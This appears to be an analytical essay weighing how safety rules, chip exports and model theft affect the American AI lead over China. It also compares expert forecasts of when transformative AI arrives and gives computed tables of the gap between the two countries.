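Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety rules under discussion would hardly affect the race. Recent bills mostly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. Alexander estimates that the tests cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI companies suggested 1% after allowing for staff time, complexity and delay. Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

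On these figures, an American model ten times as large as China's best would instead be about 9.8 times as large. If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, losing 2% of it is equivalent to a delay of about six days, and a delay of 60 to 90 days is equivalent to losing 18–26%. A wait like Amodei's is therefore a much larger intervention than the rules Alexander considers, so Alexander's argument doesn't show that such a wait would have little effect on the American lead.

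Alexander also considers a case in which the estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules follow. If each rule took 10% of the remaining compute, the company would be left with 35% of its original compute. That would delay it by about ten months, longer than the lead in *AI 2027*.

Chip exports could reduce the American lead far more than the current rules do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling and ten times as much with it. Large-scale exports of advanced American chips would reduce the ratio to about 1.7. The actual ratio for 2026 is probably about 16, because Beijing has blocked most legal imports but smuggling has continued.

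Safety rules could lengthen the American lead by making models harder to steal. Alexander points out that California's safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised transfer. In StanislavKrym's model, stealing Agent-2 brings DeepCent's arrival forward by about four months if the invasion is in March and by more than three if it is in November. If better security prevented that theft, OpenBrain would gain more time than it would lose in a full 90-day pause.

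## Expert forecasts of the lead and of when transformative AI arrives

Most published forecasts of the American lead depend on how strictly the US government enforces its export controls, and several come from people with a stake in that enforcement. Forecasts of when transformative AI arrives range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters define it differently.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

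In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has cracked down on chip smuggling, closed off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips abroad, tightened limits on chipmaking equipment and made American models harder to distil. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the systems American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by deploying its slightly weaker models faster in its armed forces and across its economy, and by selling cheap systems abroad.

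Anthropic argues that a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms, and cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The formula for the arrival gap gives a similar lead, but only if copying stops. If the ratio is 11, Chinese compute grows 1.9-fold a year as it did in 2026, and both countries share methods that improve 2.5-fold a year, a Chinese developer would be about 18 months behind. If distillation also cut the compute that developer needed fivefold, the gap would be six months. With the same saving and a ratio of six, Rhodium Group's estimate for 2027 without strict enforcement, the gap would be one or two months. Both scenarios are therefore plausible, but on these guesses distillation explains more of the difference between them than chips do.

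### Jeffrey Ding's critique

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's date was 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and recalls hearing that whole time that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two years away.

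This objection is somewhat weaker now. Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. Several prominent forecasters have also moved their dates earlier since May.

Ding's argument about adoption is stronger. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly, whereas Anthropic claims that a new military ability could reach the field within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up poor AI output. Whole armies and economies would need much longer to reorganise.

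If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a lead of 12 to 24 months in building it matters much less, and the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China has time to build a chip industry that the controls cannot restrict. One reader replied that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, which could speed up adoption as well as research.

Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, near-parity in models would be less dangerous for America than Anthropic's second scenario implies. Outcomes between the two scenarios are also possible. The two countries' industries are less separate than Anthropic suggests. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

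In ChinAI, Ding gives no alternative estimate of the lead, so his argument is mainly about how much a lead matters. He also suspects that the reason few experts criticise Anthropic is that many work there or hope to.

### The AI Futures Project on enforcement

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast also depended on export controls, but gave later dates. With weak enforcement, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, America would have a large lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or later. The scenarios differ because the group thought China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, but that controls on equipment and components could delay its independence until the late 2030s.

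It is mainly concerned that developers will lose control of AI, and it would prefer an international agreement to a race. It therefore has a less obvious stake in the matter than a company competing with Chinese developers. But it too campaigns for stricter enforcement, and it argues that a few hundred million dollars would be enough to decide the race.

The weak-enforcement forecast could come true without extremely fast Chinese growth. A Chinese national project would erase the leading American company's expected advantage of 1.5 to 2 times in three years if its annual growth factor were 14–26% higher than the company's.

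The group assumed that America would have five times China's compute through 2027, but the ratio has so far risen to about 12, even though enforcement was weak for most of 2026. There is also no public sign that China has merged its developers. If it merged them now, the combined project would need an annual growth factor 44% higher than OpenAI's to close OpenAI's threefold lead in three years.

### Views from Beijing and from Nvidia

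Leading Chinese researchers are also cautious. In January 2026, speakers at a Beijing summit put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker called even that estimate "highly optimistic". Five years from the summit is January 2031, the month DeepCent catches up in the worked example.

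Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. The lower figure is close to the national ratio of about eight at the end of 2025. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the developer Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening unnoticed, because American companies keep many of their models private.

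Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed. Yao said a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years, since China had scaled up production of electric cars and other goods very quickly. But Yao added that this would require better chipmaking and more willingness to take risks in research.

The 20% figure is a few speakers' informal judgement, and eWeek gives no calculation for it. Researchers who want more chips also have a reason to emphasise the shortage. But they know their own companies' resources, and national pride would tempt them to give a higher number.

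Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman found some support for this in the speed of individual chips. China's best chip was less than a tenth as fast as the best Western one in 2018, and about a third as fast in 2025. But Huawei's 910C was still slower than the H100, which Nvidia had been shipping since 2022. Even by this measure, the one most favourable to Huang's claim, China was about three years behind, and it made far fewer chips.

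Huang had also lobbied President Trump to allow sales to China, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion and that exports were necessary for American leadership. His claim that China was close behind strengthened that case. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

### When transformative AI arrives

The most influential recent forecast is from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system so good that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would reach the harder milestone of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks and being able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume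 that nobody deliberately slows development.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. The group used it to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. The group then extended the trend in several ways, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

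The group's dates have moved in both directions. Until early 2025, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AGI in 2027, and he then changed his forecast to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, Lifland's median date had moved later, to 2035. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for automating a company's programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

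#### Doubts about 2027

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the best reply to the new forecast. Tadepalli, who had at first largely accepted METR's findings, argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. Anthropic may also be progressing faster because it has given its researchers more chips for experiments. Doubling that compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

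Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in productivity. AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast to explain most of the acceleration. If it did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep the latest models instead of going back to an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

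This dispute matters for the American lead as well as for when transformative AI arrives. If extra chips explain much of the acceleration, China will struggle to reproduce it. But Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, though it seemed well behind six months earlier. A head start in automated research may therefore not protect a leader, at least from a rival with as many chips as Google.

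Other forecasts fall between these. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

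#### Slower forecasts

METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Its model uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the larger model, changing one assumption about how quickly longer tasks become easier for AI could move the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049.

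The slowest forecast comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date for AGI is 2050. The panel's definition of AGI, as given by Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, is AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. The panel predicted when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time it takes to convince them. They answered in April and May, six months before METR's report.

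The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about AGI whose criteria include general robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects. Progress in robotics could therefore determine when those criteria are met, even if AI had already automated most office work and research.

#### Company leaders

AI 2027 noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could autonomously do virtually all AI research and most scientific work that people can do remotely. OpenAI also has an internal goal that covers only research. According to the news site The Gentle Light, Sam Altman has said the company aims to have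 an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might miss that goal.

Lee reports that the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining the term. The report rated two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | How the forecast has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | Probably 2027 | In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
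| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | In January, Lifland's median was 2035 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Transformative AI, a "country of geniuses" | By 2028 | In January 2025, Amodei said 2026–2027 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | New model |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 2050 | 53% of experts think AI will most likely be the "technology of the century", up from 38% in the first survey |

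Recent track records favour the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. This is a good reason to doubt the 2050 date, but 18 months of progress is weaker evidence of how long the last steps to full automation will take.

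### The lead at each arrival date

The table gives the arrival gap in months, assuming the compute ratio of 12 at the end of 2026. American compute doubles every year, roughly the average that spending forecasts imply until 2030. Chinese compute grows 1.6-fold, twofold or threefold a year, except in the last row, where it grows 1.6-fold a year until the end of 2030 and threefold a year after that. Transformative AI arrives at the end of the year shown. A negative number means China gets there first.

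| Chinese growth | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower (1.6x) | 69 | 75 | 86 | 115 |
| Equal (2x) | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Faster (3x) | 23 | 18 | 9 | −13 |
| Slower until 2030, then faster | 50 | 46 | 37 | 15 |

If American and Chinese chip output grow by the same factor each year, the ratio between them stays at 12 and a later arrival of transformative AI doesn't change the American lead. If Chinese output grows only 1.6-fold a year, each year of delay adds almost six months to the lead. If it grows threefold a year, each year of delay removes more than four months, and the countries reach parity in early 2033. A later arrival therefore helps China only if its output grows faster than America's for most of the wait.

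The last row shows why the AI Futures Project could be right that transformative AI arriving in the 2030s would favour China, even though China is currently falling behind. Under Epoch AI's optimistic forecast of how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese memory, China's total compute would grow only about 1.6-fold a year until 2030, but Huawei's production would be growing much faster by then. If China's total compute then grew threefold a year, the American lead would be 15 months in 2035, and China would not catch up until 2039.

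These gaps count only compute and are much longer than the gaps between models. Suppose shared methods improve 2.5-fold a year and distillation cuts the compute China needs fivefold. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the gap then falls to ten months with slower Chinese growth, seven with equal growth and three with faster growth. If it arrives in 2030, the gap is 15 months with slower growth, seven with equal growth and zero with faster growth. The same assumptions give a lag of about five months today, close to the four months that Epoch AI measures.

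Halving the starting ratio to six, to account for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, would shorten every gap in the equal-growth row by a year.

The reason for a delay can also change the size of the gap. The table assumes that transformative AI arrives late because it turns out to be harder to build. If it arrives late because American chip supply grows more slowly, the gap narrows even if China's own growth doesn't speed up. With American compute growing 1.6-fold a year and Chinese compute doubling, the gap for an arrival in 2035 would be eight months instead of 43.

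Theft could shorten the gap at any date. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the instructions for training it, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need enough chips for the training run if it stole only the instructions. If it stole the model, it could start using it immediately, though on far fewer chips than its American rivals would have.
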